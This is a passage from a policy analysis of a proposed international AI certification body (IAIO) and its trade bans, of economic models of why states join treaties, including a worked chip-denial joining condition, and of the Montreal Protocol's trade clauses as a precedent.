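### Optional and compulsory enforcement

The scheme has two versions, which Harack calls "basic" and "strong". In the basic version, each participating country decides for itself whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries. In the strong version, a country must write the restrictions into its own law before the IAIO will certify it, perhaps after a transition period.

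The full proposal presents the strong version as an option. Trager, Kreps and Harack, who co-wrote it, go further in their summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*. They make the import ban one of the standards a country would have to meet, and say the export ban could be another.

Governments often fail to punish a country that breaks an international agreement. Punishing it means losing exports, paying higher prices or starting a diplomatic row, so each government would rather leave it to the others. The strong version addresses this by writing the restrictions into members' laws in advance. They would apply to any country that lost its certificate, without governments having to make a new decision each time. A government that wanted to keep trading with that country would have to break its own commitment and risk its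 own certificate, or persuade other members to change the standard.

This is a good argument about laws, but it doesn't show that governments would enforce them. A government could keep the ban on its books and not fund its inspectors. The IAIO would have to detect this, which would be difficult wherever the violations themselves are hard to see. The strong version also makes withdrawing a certificate a much bigger step, because all members must then close their markets to the country, whereas in the basic version they can respond as they like. Board members who would share the cost of closing markets may prefer to overlook a violation.

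Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the departure of one key state could undo the strong version. If the United States gave up its certificate, the remaining members would all have to bar American AI products, which many of their companies rely on. Some governments would choose the products over the certificate and leave as well. Each departure would shrink the market open to certificate holders, until the remaining members made the restrictions voluntary or abandoned them. Trager and colleagues think the departure of a few large markets could set this off. Under the basic version, members could keep trading with the United States and preserve the organisation, but the United States might then face no penalty for leaving.

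They also expect the strong version to need more political will initially, though politicians could present it to voters as a serious attempt to deal with the problem. A transition period would help, because members could learn what the restrictions cost before they became compulsory.

### Applying the import rule to a car

Suppose Germany and Japan are certified and a third country, Country U, is not. A software supplier in Germany uses a coding model from Country U to write the program that runs a car's parking sensors. A German manufacturer ships the car, which contains that program but no AI model, to Japan. Meanwhile, a Japanese insurance company sends its paperwork over the internet to the same model in Country U and gets summaries back.

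Whether the import rule covers these cases depends on which version of it a government adopts. In their abstract, Trager and colleagues would prohibit the import of goods "whose supply chains embody AI from non-IAIO-certified jurisdictions". This could mean goods that contain AI from uncertified countries, or AI-containing goods from uncertified countries. The first reading might cover the German car, but the second would not. Their other versions are clearer but do not agree with each other, as the table shows. The table also adds a third case, a car made in Country U with a voice assistant that runs on a certified country's model.

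| Statement of the rule | German car, code written with Country U's model | Car from Country U, certified voice assistant | Japanese insurer using Country U's model online |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI products may involve only certified countries | Barred if the car counts as an AI product | Barred | Barred if online use counts as importing a product |
| Any AI involved in developing a product must have been trained in a certified country | Barred | Allowed | Outside the rule, unless the insurer is developing a product |
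| No goods that integrate AI systems from uncertified countries | Allowed | Allowed | Outside the rule, because no goods are involved |

A Japanese customs officer would see a German car with German papers. An ordinary certificate of origin gives the country where the goods were made or last substantially changed, but not the tools that programmers used. Examining the software would not help much, because the car's computers hold compiled code, the machine instructions generated from the source code, which does not normally show whether a person or an AI model wrote the source.

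To answer the question, a certificate would have to list every model that each software supplier had used, with its version, where the developer trained it, and whether that country was certified at the time. Someone would also need to decide what share of AI-written code was small enough to ignore. The manufacturer could not honestly sign the certificate without detailed records from all its suppliers, and a programmer may copy a few lines from a website without knowing that a model wrote them.

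The place of training can also be unclear. A company from Country U might rent processors in Germany and train its model there under a German licence. That model would satisfy the rule on where training takes place, but would probably fail a rule that excluded uncertified countries from the whole supply chain. Or a German company might train a model in Germany on text that Country U's model had produced.

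Trager and colleagues mention that one way to trace goods that look alike is to audit every business that handles them. The Forest Stewardship Council does this for timber, so wood with its label passes only between certified companies. Trager and colleagues add that new technical standards can attach a similar record to digital files. But a sawmill receives physical logs, and each company can check its purchases against its sales. A supplier can use a coding model without buying or receiving anything an auditor could count, and a file with no record might come from a person, a certified model or an uncertified one.

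In practice Japan would have to rely on Germany. Trager and colleagues note that global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" to regulators who cannot rely on each other's standards. If German law already barred companies from using Country U's model, Japan could accept German cars without asking about their software. German authorities would have to catch the supplier, using company records, audits and tips from employees. Large companies with a lot to lose would probably obey. A small contractor would run little risk, especially if its programmers used the model on their own laptops.

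The insurance company's case involves no goods, so customs has no part in it. Japan could order internet providers to block the model's address, forbid payments to its developer, and fine companies that used it. Companies could get around all of these measures, because internet traffic is usually encrypted and a reseller in another country could offer the same model under a different name. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists the detection of unauthorised AI deployment or inference (running a trained model) among its topics for research.

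Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods, and expect that export control systems will have to keep evolving as a result. But export controls work by punishing a seller within the government's reach. When Japan bans an import, the seller is abroad and only the buyer is in Japan, so better export controls would not solve the problem of enforcing the ban.

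The import ban can be worthwhile without catching every user. A company that wants to earn substantial income in Japan has to advertise, sign contracts and collect payments, all of which the authorities can see. A ban on AI services and products that contain a model could cut off most of that income, which would be enough to discourage relocation. Extending the ban to everything AI helped design would add a lot of paperwork and catch few violations.

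### Models that anyone can download

Openly released weights weaken even the narrower rule. If a developer in Country U publishes its model's weights, a German company can download them and run the model on its own computers. The company then pays no foreign supplier and calls no online service, so an investigator would have to examine its machines, and might find only a renamed copy.

The company could also train the model further on its own data, and the result would be partly a product of Country U and partly of Germany. A rule based on where training took place would have to state whether the original training, the later training or both determine a model's origin. If the original training does, every adapted version stays banned, and German regulators would have to trace which model each version came from. If the later training does, any company could make a banned model legal with a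 few hours of work.

The ban also puts less economic pressure on a developer that gives its model away, since it may not depend on foreign sales. It might be seeking influence, or making its money from customers at home. The export rule remains more effective, because the developer still needs chips to train its next model.

Certified countries could control what their own developers release, and Trager and colleagues would have regulators require security measures against the unauthorised copying and export of weights. These measures would not affect weights released from Country U. The United States met a similar limit in January 2025, when the Biden administration first placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), the rule created a category for closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A government can hardly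 license the export of a file that is already freely available online. The Trump administration abandoned the rule a few months later.

### Criticism and later work

Most parts of the proposal fit together. Certification gives countries a reason to regulate, the trade rules make the certificate valuable, and national inspection protects commercial secrets. The exception is the definition of AI in traded goods, which is not yet coherent. But a coherent design does not show that governments would adopt it. Trager and colleagues do not estimate what an import ban would cost the countries that imposed it, which is one of the first things a finance ministry would want to know. They hoped that a summit would lead to agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. Governments met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 but did not create an IAIO.

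*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that some researchers think neither new agreements nor new institutions are feasible in the near future. They would rather strengthen the bodies that already deal with AI, such as the G7, the Council of Europe and the national safety institutes. The review describes the IAIO as requiring certified states to restrict trade, so it treats the strong version as the proposal. The feasibility objection would apply less to the basic version, because a few countries could start it with ordinary legislation.

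Leicht argues more broadly in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that national interests, political incentives and bad timing make it nearly impossible to govern AI internationally in advance, and that researchers should work on how countries would respond once transformative AI is in use. His argument is particularly strong against a compulsory import ban, which would require governments to give up useful products before any disaster has persuaded voters that they should. It is weaker against certifying countries alone, which governments could begin without restricting trade.

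Belfield objects that the aviation, shipping and money-laundering bodies on which Trager and colleagues model their proposal have no non-proliferation regime to support them, whereas the IAEA has the NPT. The export rule could supply part of such a regime if the main chip producers adopted it.

Certification would also require comparing very different national laws. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), national rules differ on whether a duty to report specifies a recipient, a deadline and a penalty, and on whether a bad test result has any consequences. Some countries, including France and Singapore, use only outright bans, while others permit an activity under conditions. An agreement written in one of these forms is hard to apply in countries that use the other. The IAIO could set the required outcomes and let countries choose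 their methods, as Trager and colleagues intend, but deciding which countries had passed would then take more judgement.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) already grades countries on their rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, in tiers from S at the top to D. A country reaches tier B with a policy specific to agents, while the two higher tiers also require regulatory action. The index also uses public searches to record whether countries have compliance or market-access rules for AI services from abroad. Public searches are enough for a ranking, but a country that stood to lose its export markets would demand much better evidence, and so would the countries buying from it.

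Trager and colleagues have not published a revised edition through their institute, whose website still offered the September 2023 text in late 2026. Several of them have since worked on prerequisites for certification. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), Trager used the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to call for an international system of reports from AI developers and compute providers, which he said would help detect attempts to avoid national rules. Trager, Reuel and Heim also contributed to *What should be internationalised in AI governance*, a 2024 comparison of nine policy areas that found that international rules for compute providers would have strong benefits.

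Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, argue that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether countries can check that the others are keeping it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the difficulty as proving compliance to another government without giving away important secrets. An IAIO would face this problem with every frontier country it certified. Training records and safety test results would be the most convincing evidence that a regulator was doing its job, but the companies it regulated would be very reluctant to share them.

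## How the clauses change a state's choice to join

MIRI's chip clause and the market closures that Trager and colleagues propose are both based on the assumption that a government will join a treaty if staying out costs it enough. Economists have studied that assumption since the 1990s, mostly for climate treaties, because governments kept agreeing on climate goals and then missing them. They use models to estimate how high the cost has to be and which countries would stay out anyway.

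### Why a country would rather stay out

A country free-rides when it benefits from other countries' efforts without making a comparable effort itself. This is a problem in climate policy because every country benefits when one cuts emissions, but the country making the cut pays the full cost. An AI treaty could have the same problem. If it made a catastrophe less likely, non-parties would be safer too, and their companies could go on training models that members' companies had given up.

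In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett treats such problems as versions of the prisoners' dilemma. In this game each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone cooperated. People within a country can escape the dilemma by signing a contract that a court will enforce. No court can reliably enforce agreements between countries, so Barrett argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying in and complying than by leaving.

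In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calculated how little countries would do to cut emissions if each considered only its own interest. In the simplest version of his model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price of θγ, where γ is the damage that one more ton of carbon dioxide does to the whole world and θ is the country's share of the world economy. A country with a tenth of the world economy therefore sets a tenth of the efficient price. In a world of ten equal countries, total effort would be 10% of the efficient level. With countries of their actual sizes, it would be about 12%.

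When Nordhaus assumed identical countries, only groups of two or three held together, and their effort fell far short of the efficient level. Each new member makes the group's target stricter, because the group now counts the damage to one more country. The target moves further from what any member would do alone, until a member does better by leaving and benefiting from what the others still do. Ten identical countries would form five pairs, with twice the effort of no treaty but only a fifth of the efficient level.

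Whether governments face this dilemma over frontier AI depends on what they believe about the risk. A government that agreed with MIRI that superintelligence would kill its own population would gain nothing by staying out of a treaty to build it, so the treaty would not need to penalise it. The trade clauses are mainly aimed at governments that expect large economic gains and think the danger is small, because they would have strong reason to free-ride.

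Nordhaus also assumes that each extra ton of carbon does about the same damage. He notes that a catastrophic threshold would change the problem, because many combinations of countries could keep the world below it, and a treaty that survived one departure might not survive several. MIRI describes a more extreme case for AI, in which one country could cross the threshold alone.

### Barrett's sanctions and Nordhaus's climate club

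Barrett points out, in an argument he developed in a 1997 paper, that once members restrict trade with countries that stay out, each country prefers to join if enough others do. He compares this to a coordination game, in which everyone wants to do what the others are doing, like drivers choosing a side of the road. Keeping the treaty's promises after joining remains a prisoners' dilemma.

Barrett reviewed existing environmental treaties in his 2003 book *Environment and Statecraft*. According to Nordhaus's summary, very few of them got countries to do much more for a global public good than they would have done anyway, and those that succeeded included penalties unrelated to the treaty's subject. A whaling treaty, for example, might put duties on a violator's other exports.

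In Nordhaus's climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price, which each can reach through a tax or tradable permits, and charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. Most other proposals would tax imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus thinks that would recruit few countries, because much pollution comes from producing things that are never exported. The United States, for instance, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

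He divided the world into 15 regions and tested 44 versions of the club, combining four carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with tariffs from zero to 10%. In each version, a computer program picked random groups of one or more regions and let them join or leave the club if every region in the group gained, until it could find no more groups that met this condition.

No region joined when the tariff was zero. At a carbon price of $25, tariffs of 2% to 3% were enough to bring in every region. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5% to get most of the benefit, and at $100 some regions stayed out even with a 10% tariff. The cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of staying out stays the same for a given tariff. An agreement like MIRI's, whose members give up large training runs, resembles the club with a $100 carbon price. Belfield's, which lets members train under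 regulation, is closer to the club with a $25 price.

Nordhaus estimates the incentive for the United States to join a $25 club if the other rich countries had already formed one. Without a tariff, the United States does $8.2 billion a year better by staying out. With a 4% tariff, it does $44.1 billion a year better by joining, because it avoids a trade loss of $15.6 billion and gains $36.7 billion from charging the tariff to the countries still outside. Without that gain, joining would be worth only about $7 billion a year.

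Nordhaus's results for tariffs may not carry over to chip export bans, because a country that refuses to sell chips collects no tariff and loses the sale. He assumed that governments would first amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation. His results changed little when he altered most of his assumptions, but at the higher carbon prices they changed considerably with the cost of cutting emissions. The equivalent for an AI treaty, the cost of compliance, is also its most uncertain number.

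### Later tests of the club

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped the assumption that non-members don't retaliate against the tariffs. Their model covers 19 countries and regions and 18 industries. A core group starts the club and charges non-members the tariffs that most benefit club members, typically around 17%. Non-members respond with their own tariffs, and each country then decides whether to join.

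The club still worked, but how well depended on which countries started it. For each core group, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would join. With only the European Union in the core, that price was $36 a ton, which cut global emissions by 13.4%. Adding the United States raised the price to $53, and adding China as well raised it to $89, which cut emissions by 28%. The best possible policy would cut them by 41%.

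Farrokhi and Lashkaripour also followed how membership spread. When the European Union and the United States began together, Brazil, Canada, South Korea and Turkey found it worthwhile to join at once because they trade heavily with the founders. Their membership made the penalty larger for everyone else, so Russia and much of Latin America followed, and China joined some rounds later. India and Australia came last. To guarantee that pressure kept building, the researchers assumed that leaving damages a country's reputation more as the club grows, but they checked that no single country would want to leave even without that assumption.

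By contrast, taxing imports only for their carbon content achieved about 3% of what full cooperation could. An AI import ban that covers only goods containing uncertified AI has a similar weakness, because it does not affect the AI a country uses at home.

*The Optimal Design of Climate Agreements* (Bourany, 2025) models a climate club whose designer chooses the carbon price, the tariff and the members together. The best club had a carbon price of $110 a ton and a 50% tariff on outsiders, but left out Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran. These countries export oil and gas, so a carbon tax costs them a great deal, and they trade relatively little in other goods. A tariff can take away no more than a country gains from trade, so no tariff was high enough to make them join.

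When Bourany added tariffs on oil and gas, every country joined, including those that export large amounts of them. Likewise, treaty members could back up chip denial with an import ban against a country that makes its own AI chips.

Bourany also found that a club with a high carbon price and moderate tariffs was less stable when non-members retaliated jointly. A large enough club could overcome this by threatening a bigger trade war. He reads a 2021 study by Hagen and Schneider as a warning that the costs of such a war can outweigh the climate benefits.

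Most of these models use tariffs. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, studied an embargo, which is closer to chip denial. They modelled two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and in how much pollution harms them. For some parameter values, the threat of an embargo kept a global agreement from collapsing. For others, it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

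### A joining condition for a chip treaty

A simple condition shows how these results carry over to AI. Suppose N states are considering a treaty and k others have already joined. Each member imposes a loss p on every non-party by refusing to sell it chips or closing a market to it. A member's net loss from complying is c, which includes the training it gives up, minus any safety it gains from its own restraint. It also loses q for each non-party it restricts trade with.

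A state that stays out loses k·p. A state that joins pays c and has to restrict trade with the N − 1 − k states that are still outside. It therefore joins if

k·p > c + (N − 1 − k)·q

Solving for k gives the tipping point, the number of members above which joining is the better choice:

k > (c + (N − 1)·q) / (p + q)

Suppose there are ten states, with illustrative values of p = 1, c = 4 and q = 0.25 in arbitrary units. The tipping point is 6.25 / 1.25 = 5, so a state joins only if more than five others are in. With exactly five, it loses 5 whether it joins or not. If restricting trade did not hurt members (q = 0), more than four others would be enough.

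The treaty has two stable outcomes, one in which no state joins and one in which all ten do. If no state has joined, the first to do so loses 4 by complying and 2.25 by restricting trade with the other nine, and it avoids no penalty, so it stays out. If the other nine have joined, the last state loses 9 by staying out and only 4 by joining, so it joins. This is Barrett's coordination game. At least seven states would have to join together for each to be better off than if it had stayed out, and a treaty could arrange this by taking effect only after the seventh ratification.

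Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group could start and then expand, partly because the prospect of a smaller agreement may make a wider one easier to reach. In the example, this works only for states that lose little by complying, perhaps because they already regulate AI. If c were 1 for such states, four of them could form a stable group. States whose c was 4 would still not join, and would keep waiting for six members.

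Now suppose that one of the ten states makes its own chips, so it loses only 0.3 from each member's refusal to sell. Even if the other nine join, it loses 9 × 0.3 = 2.7 by staying out and would lose 4 by joining, so it stays out. It would join only if p were above about 0.44. If members also closed their markets to its AI services, and it lost another 0.2 per member, its loss from staying out would rise to 9 × 0.5 = 4.5 and it would join.

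The table changes one number at a time.

| Change to the example | Others that must already be in before a state joins |
|---|---|
| None (p = 1, c = 4, q = 0.25) | 6 |
| Restricting trade costs members nothing (q = 0) | 5 |
| Members profit from the restriction, as with a tariff (q = −0.25) | 3 |
| Each non-party retaliates, costing every member another 0.5 | 7 |
| Compliance costs twice as much (c = 8) | 9 |
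| The state makes its own chips (p = 0.3) | It never joins |

The chip-making state can also weaken the treaty for everyone else. While it keeps its chips to itself, the other nine stay in, because each would lose 8 by leaving and only 4.25 by staying. If it sold chips to any state that left, and this halved the loss from leaving to 4, the treaty would collapse. A rival bloc with its own chip supply could do the same.

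### What the condition leaves out

The condition treats all members alike, which suits tariffs better than chip export denial. Each country that raises a tariff closes one more market, so a non-party's loss grows with the number of members. But a non-party that needs chips can get by with one willing seller. Suppose only three of the ten states make chips, and a non-party loses 9 if all three refuse to sell to it and nothing otherwise. Every other state then does better by joining once those three have joined, however few other members there are. If one of the three stays out, export denial has no effect, even with nine members.

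Whether the chip suppliers join matters much more than how many states sign. The threat of chip denial gives a supplier with its own chips no reason to join, so it needs another one. Belfield, for example, argues that a country with costly safety rules will not want to equip a compute haven.

States may also give up more by complying as more states join. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour found that as their club grew, demand for fuel fell, fuel became cheaper, and using it outside the club became more attractive. For AI the effect could be much stronger. Under a treaty that freezes training, the last non-party would be the only country still building better models, which might give it a very large economic or military advantage. Suppose each member added 0.6 to the value of staying out. With nine members, a state would lose 9 by staying out but 4 + 5.4 = 9.4 by joining. No number of members would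 then be enough to make joining the better choice. A treaty that let members keep training under regulation would have much less of this problem.

### Threats that hurt the sender

A threat is credible if whoever made it would benefit from carrying it out. Nordhaus's tariff is credible because when a large group of buyers taxes imports, the price foreign sellers receive falls, so they pay part of the tax. He contrasts it with European sanctions on Russian energy companies, which would also raise energy prices in Europe.

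Chip denial also hurts the country that imposes it, because its chip makers lose customers. An outright ban on AI imports hurts the countries that impose it too, because they collect no tariff revenue and their companies lose a useful product. A tariff on AI services from non-parties would be closer to Nordhaus's design, but governments would find it hard to collect on services that people buy online.

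A credible threat may never have to be carried out. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how the United States put tariffs on steel imports in 2002. The WTO ruled against them, which gave the European Union the right to retaliate. The EU planned tariffs on politically sensitive products such as citrus fruit from Florida, a state that was closely contested in the 2000 presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

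In that case the European Union had a legal right to retaliate and could choose goods that would hurt American politicians more than European shoppers. Barrett doubts that strong trade restrictions in a climate treaty would be as credible or as legitimate. He prefers separate, linked agreements on particular gases and industries, each with enforcement that suits it.

Members of a chip treaty would find it hardest to keep up the threat against a country that was never going to join. In the example, the nine members together lose 2.25 a year by denying chips to the state that makes its own, and they gain no new member. Each would save 0.25 by quietly selling to that state again, and would probably gain more, because a buyer with few suppliers will pay a high price. Trager and colleagues' rule that a country must restrict trade to keep its own certificate is meant to remove this temptation.

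If members think a non-party might build dangerous AI, slowing it down is worth the lost chip sales, so they would deny it chips even if the threat persuaded no one to join. The threat is therefore more credible against a feared rival than its cost suggests. It is less credible against a small country that only wants chips for its universities and hospitals, because members have little to fear from that country and would probably be the first to ask for exceptions.

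### Denial that speeds up a rival industry

The analysis so far has held p, the loss from denial, constant. But a country that cannot import chips has a strong reason to make them, and its own chip makers get a home market without foreign competition. As they improve, the country loses less from denial, so the treaty could weaken its own penalty. China's chip industry is the obvious case to examine.

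Suppose that nine members deny chips to the tenth state, which begins with no chip industry. It loses 9 in the first year, but its own production then cuts the loss by a fifth each year. The loss falls to 7.2 in the second year and drops below 4, the yearly cost of compliance, in the fifth.

A government that considers only the first year would join. Over ten years, it would lose 40.2 by staying out, almost the same as the 40 it would lose by complying. Over eleven years, it would lose 41.1 by staying out and 44 by complying, so a government planning that far ahead would stay out. These totals leave out the cost of building the domestic industry, which could be very large, and give later years the same weight as early ones. Including that cost or giving later years less weight would make joining more attractive. If domestic production improved faster, staying out would become the better choice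 sooner.

The same figures suggest that a short treaty could give a non-party more reason to join than a long one. If the treaty were certain to end after five years, the non-party would lose 30.3 by staying out and 20 by joining, and it would have little time to profit from its own factories. But a government that doubted the end date would still have a reason to build factories.

How fast p falls depends largely on whether the non-party can get chip-making equipment. If it can make its own, or buys enough before the treaty starts, the threat may be useful to members for only a few years.

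### Penalties or benefits

Members could also reward countries for joining. In the condition, a benefit s that goes only to members is added to the left side:

k·p + s > c + (N − 1 − k)·q

With s = 2, a state in the original example would join once four others were in, instead of six. The chip-making state would also join if all the others were in, because 2.7 + 2 is more than 4. A benefit can lead a country to join even if chip denial hardly affects it, provided the country wants what the members offer.

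Members must be able to keep the benefit from non-parties. They can do this with access to a model over the internet, but not with published research. Nordhaus lists the ability to exclude non-members at low cost among the conditions for a successful club. Trager and colleagues propose that an international body share safe AI technology, a benefit much like the one in O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace*.

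If every state joins, the penalties are never used and cost nothing, but members must keep paying for the benefits every year, so benefits cost the most when the treaty succeeds. Barrett argues that payments alone hardly change how much cooperation a treaty can sustain if members also need a credible reason to keep paying. In his account, payments under the Montreal Protocol shifted the difficulty to getting rich countries to pay.

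Bargaining over benefits can also break up a group. Nordhaus imagines three regions that gain 300 by cooperating and take 100 each. Two of them can then agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can make a better offer to one of the other two, so no division is stable. He therefore left payments out of his model, apart from suggesting an exemption for poor countries. A fixed benefit that every member receives, such as the right to buy chips, gives members less to bargain over.

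Governments sometimes offer to do more if others do the same, but Barrett is sceptical that such offers change what other countries do. In 1992 the European Community offered to adopt a tax on carbon and energy if other industrial countries did so too. They refused, and the Community dropped the tax. Before the Kyoto Protocol, Europe offered to cut emissions by 15% on similar terms and eventually settled for 8%. An offer to pause AI development if a rival pauses has the same form, and a rival that would rather keep building can decline. But if the rival is reluctant only because it fears being left behind, the offer may be enough to persuade it to pause.

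### What keeps members in

A state that has joined can reconsider its membership every year. The trade clauses discourage it from leaving, because it would then face the penalties itself. They are much less of a deterrent to the largest members, whose departure would also remove much of the pressure on everyone else.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines a cap on training compute like the one MIRI proposes. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some weaker states with a real ability to develop AI have not, and that no member can switch off another's chips. He thinks the great powers would then lose little materially by breaking the agreement, and would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

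He adds that reputation matters most when states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, and that nobody can be sure they will. If a country expected its AI to make trading partners unnecessary, neither its reputation nor the loss of trade would deter it.

Finke's main worry is that a non-party that had been far behind could obtain enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit. Members would want to leave before it overtook them, so he would let any member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. He chose that period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months. He reports that about 28% of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had notice periods of four months or less. Without such a non-party, he would not recommend a withdrawal clause.

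Chip denial therefore helps keep the treaty together even if it persuades no state to join, because it makes the event Finke fears less likely. The twelve months' notice in MIRI's draft would give members more time to respond to a departure, but a government that feared being overtaken might break the rules without giving notice.

Finke would also have the agreement run for five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions under which members could safely raise the compute limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A fixed term makes joining easier for a government that is unsure about the risks, because the government gives up less. But Finke warns that companies confident that the agreement would lapse could spend its last years preparing to train much larger models.

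## What older treaties with trade clauses against non-parties achieved

Economic models can show when a trade penalty should make a country join a treaty, but not whether governments behave that way. Members of older treaties have restricted trade with non-parties in ozone-depleting chemicals, the ingredients of chemical weapons, and tuna, and a group of nuclear exporters has applied a similar rule without a treaty. Most of the targeted countries eventually joined or changed their behavior. The main exceptions had military reasons for staying out, and some governments may stay out of an AI treaty because they see military value in frontier models.

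### The Montreal Protocol's trade bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean electronics. They also break down the ozone layer, which shields life on Earth from ultraviolet radiation. In September 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs and halons, which are related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Developed countries would halve their production and consumption of the main CFCs by 1998. Governments later agreed to phase out these CFCs completely, by the end of 1995 in developed countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

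A country outside the Montreal Protocol could have undermined it by making CFCs for everyone else. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives two purposes for the trade bans, getting every country to join and stopping producers from moving to countries that had not.

The 1987 text of *Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required members to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-parties within a year of the Protocol taking effect. The export ban applied only to developing-country members, starting in 1993. Rich exporters faced an accounting rule instead. The Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, a country could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so selling CFCs to a non-party used up part of its own allowance.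 An amendment agreed in London in 1990 extended the export ban to all members.

Article 4 also covers goods that contain the chemicals. In 1991 the members drew up a list of six kinds of product, including refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and fire extinguishers. The list took effect in May 1992, and members that had not objected to it had a year to stop importing those products from non-parties. The members never made lists for the chemicals they added to the Protocol later. By then the main producers had joined, and the chemicals would be phased out before a product ban could start.

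The most ambitious part of the Montreal Protocol's trade clause concerned goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards and frozen food. Members had five years to decide whether a ban was feasible. Their technical panel reported in 1993 that laboratories could find traces in some goods, at great expense, but that solvents used on electronics left nothing to detect. The panel thought the cost far outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer, and the members dropped the idea. Customs officers would have the same difficulty detecting that a car's software was written with an uncertified AI model.

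Under the current text of UNEP's *Article 4*, a country that has joined the Montreal Protocol but has not accepted its limits on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for trade in that chemical. This gave members a new reason to ratify each time the Protocol was amended to add chemicals. A frontier AI treaty might need a similar rule, which would let it lower its compute threshold and deny chips to members that refused the new limit, without expelling them.

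Paragraph 8 of the Montreal Protocol's Article 4 lets members trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties finds that it is fully complying and has submitted data to prove it. The 1987 text allowed only imports from such a country, and members later extended the exemption to exports. Under UNEP's *Decision IV/17C*, a non-party that declared its compliance and submitted its data by 31 March 1993 would be provisionally exempt from the export bans until the members' next meeting. UNEP's *Trade with non-parties in compliance with the Protocol* lists decisions on applying the exemption to Colombia in 1992, to Belgium, Poland and Portugal in 2005, and to Bahrain, Kenya and five other countries in 2012. The later cases concerned members that had not yet ratified an amendment. In practice the exemption mostly protected countries that were slow to ratify, and countries that rejected the Protocol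 did not use it to stay out permanently.

### Who joined, and what brought them in

The dates of the trade bans and of the most important accessions lie close together.

| Date | Trade measures and funding | Membership |
|---|---|---|
| January 1989 | The Protocol takes effect | Mostly industrial countries; few developing countries |
| January 1990 | Ban on importing the main CFCs and halons from non-parties | |
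| June 1990 | London meeting extends the export ban and agrees a fund for developing countries | |
| June 1991 | | China joins |
| 1992 | List of products containing CFCs takes effect in May | South Korea and India join |
| January 1993 | Ban on exporting the main CFCs and halons to non-parties | |
| Late 1993 | Members drop the ban on goods made with CFCs | |
| September 1997 | Members agree to license all trade in the chemicals by 2000 | 163 parties; 24 non-parties with about 120 million people |
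| 2009 | | Every country has joined |

South Korea provides the best evidence that the trade clause worked. Its factories made 36% of the controlled chemicals the country used in 1989 and 52% a year later, and the OECD thought self-sufficiency was probably within reach. A ban on exporting the chemicals to South Korea would therefore have hurt it only briefly. But South Korea also exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, much of it to the United States and Europe, and the Montreal Protocol threatened that trade. Financial help was a weaker motive, because the government first estimated that adapting would cost much more than it could expect to receive from the fund. South Korea joined in 1992 and later agreed not to draw on the fund.

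The threat to electronics came largely from the proposed ban on goods made with CFCs, which members abandoned in 1993, a year after South Korea joined. A threat can evidently influence a government before anyone knows whether it is workable. A threatened import ban on everything designed with uncertified AI might also influence governments for a few years, although a finance ministry that knew members had abandoned the CFC ban would have less reason to believe the threat.

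China and India, by contrast, had home markets large enough to support their own CFC industries, and both said they would join only if they got adequate financial help. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund began with $160 million for 1991 to 1993, and members added $80 million to cover China and India. China ratified the Protocol and the London Amendment on the same day in June 1991. By 2005 the fund had approved about $623 million for China, according to UNEP's *Decision XVII/30*.

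The OECD study suggests that the fund and the trade bans worked in sequence. The fund brought in China and India, which together had nearly 40% of the world's population. The remaining non-parties then had few countries left to trade with, so the bans made staying out expensive for nearly all of them. This is the tipping point that Scott Barrett's models predict. The countries that had to be paid to join were those whose own industries protected them from the bans, much like the chip-making state in the worked example.

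The timing fits other explanations too. The import ban had been in the text since 1987, yet very few developing countries other than Mexico joined before the London meeting, which suggests that the fund drew in the others. But the London meeting also extended the export ban to rich countries, which made most of the world's CFCs, so the trade penalty and the funding increased at the same time.

Substitutes also became available in those years. American industries insisted in 1987 that they had no affordable alternative to CFCs, which they used in goods and services worth $28 billion a year. Many replaced them sooner or more cheaply than they had predicted, and some electronics firms saved money by redesigning production to need no cleaning solvent. DuPont, the largest American producer, had already announced in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, given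 the right incentives. Rabe (2026) argues that some American firms were developing and patenting the next generation of chemicals and saw the Protocol's mix of trade restrictions and subsidies as a way to spread their use worldwide. A developing country that joined in 1992 could see that the old chemicals had no commercial future, regardless of Article 4.

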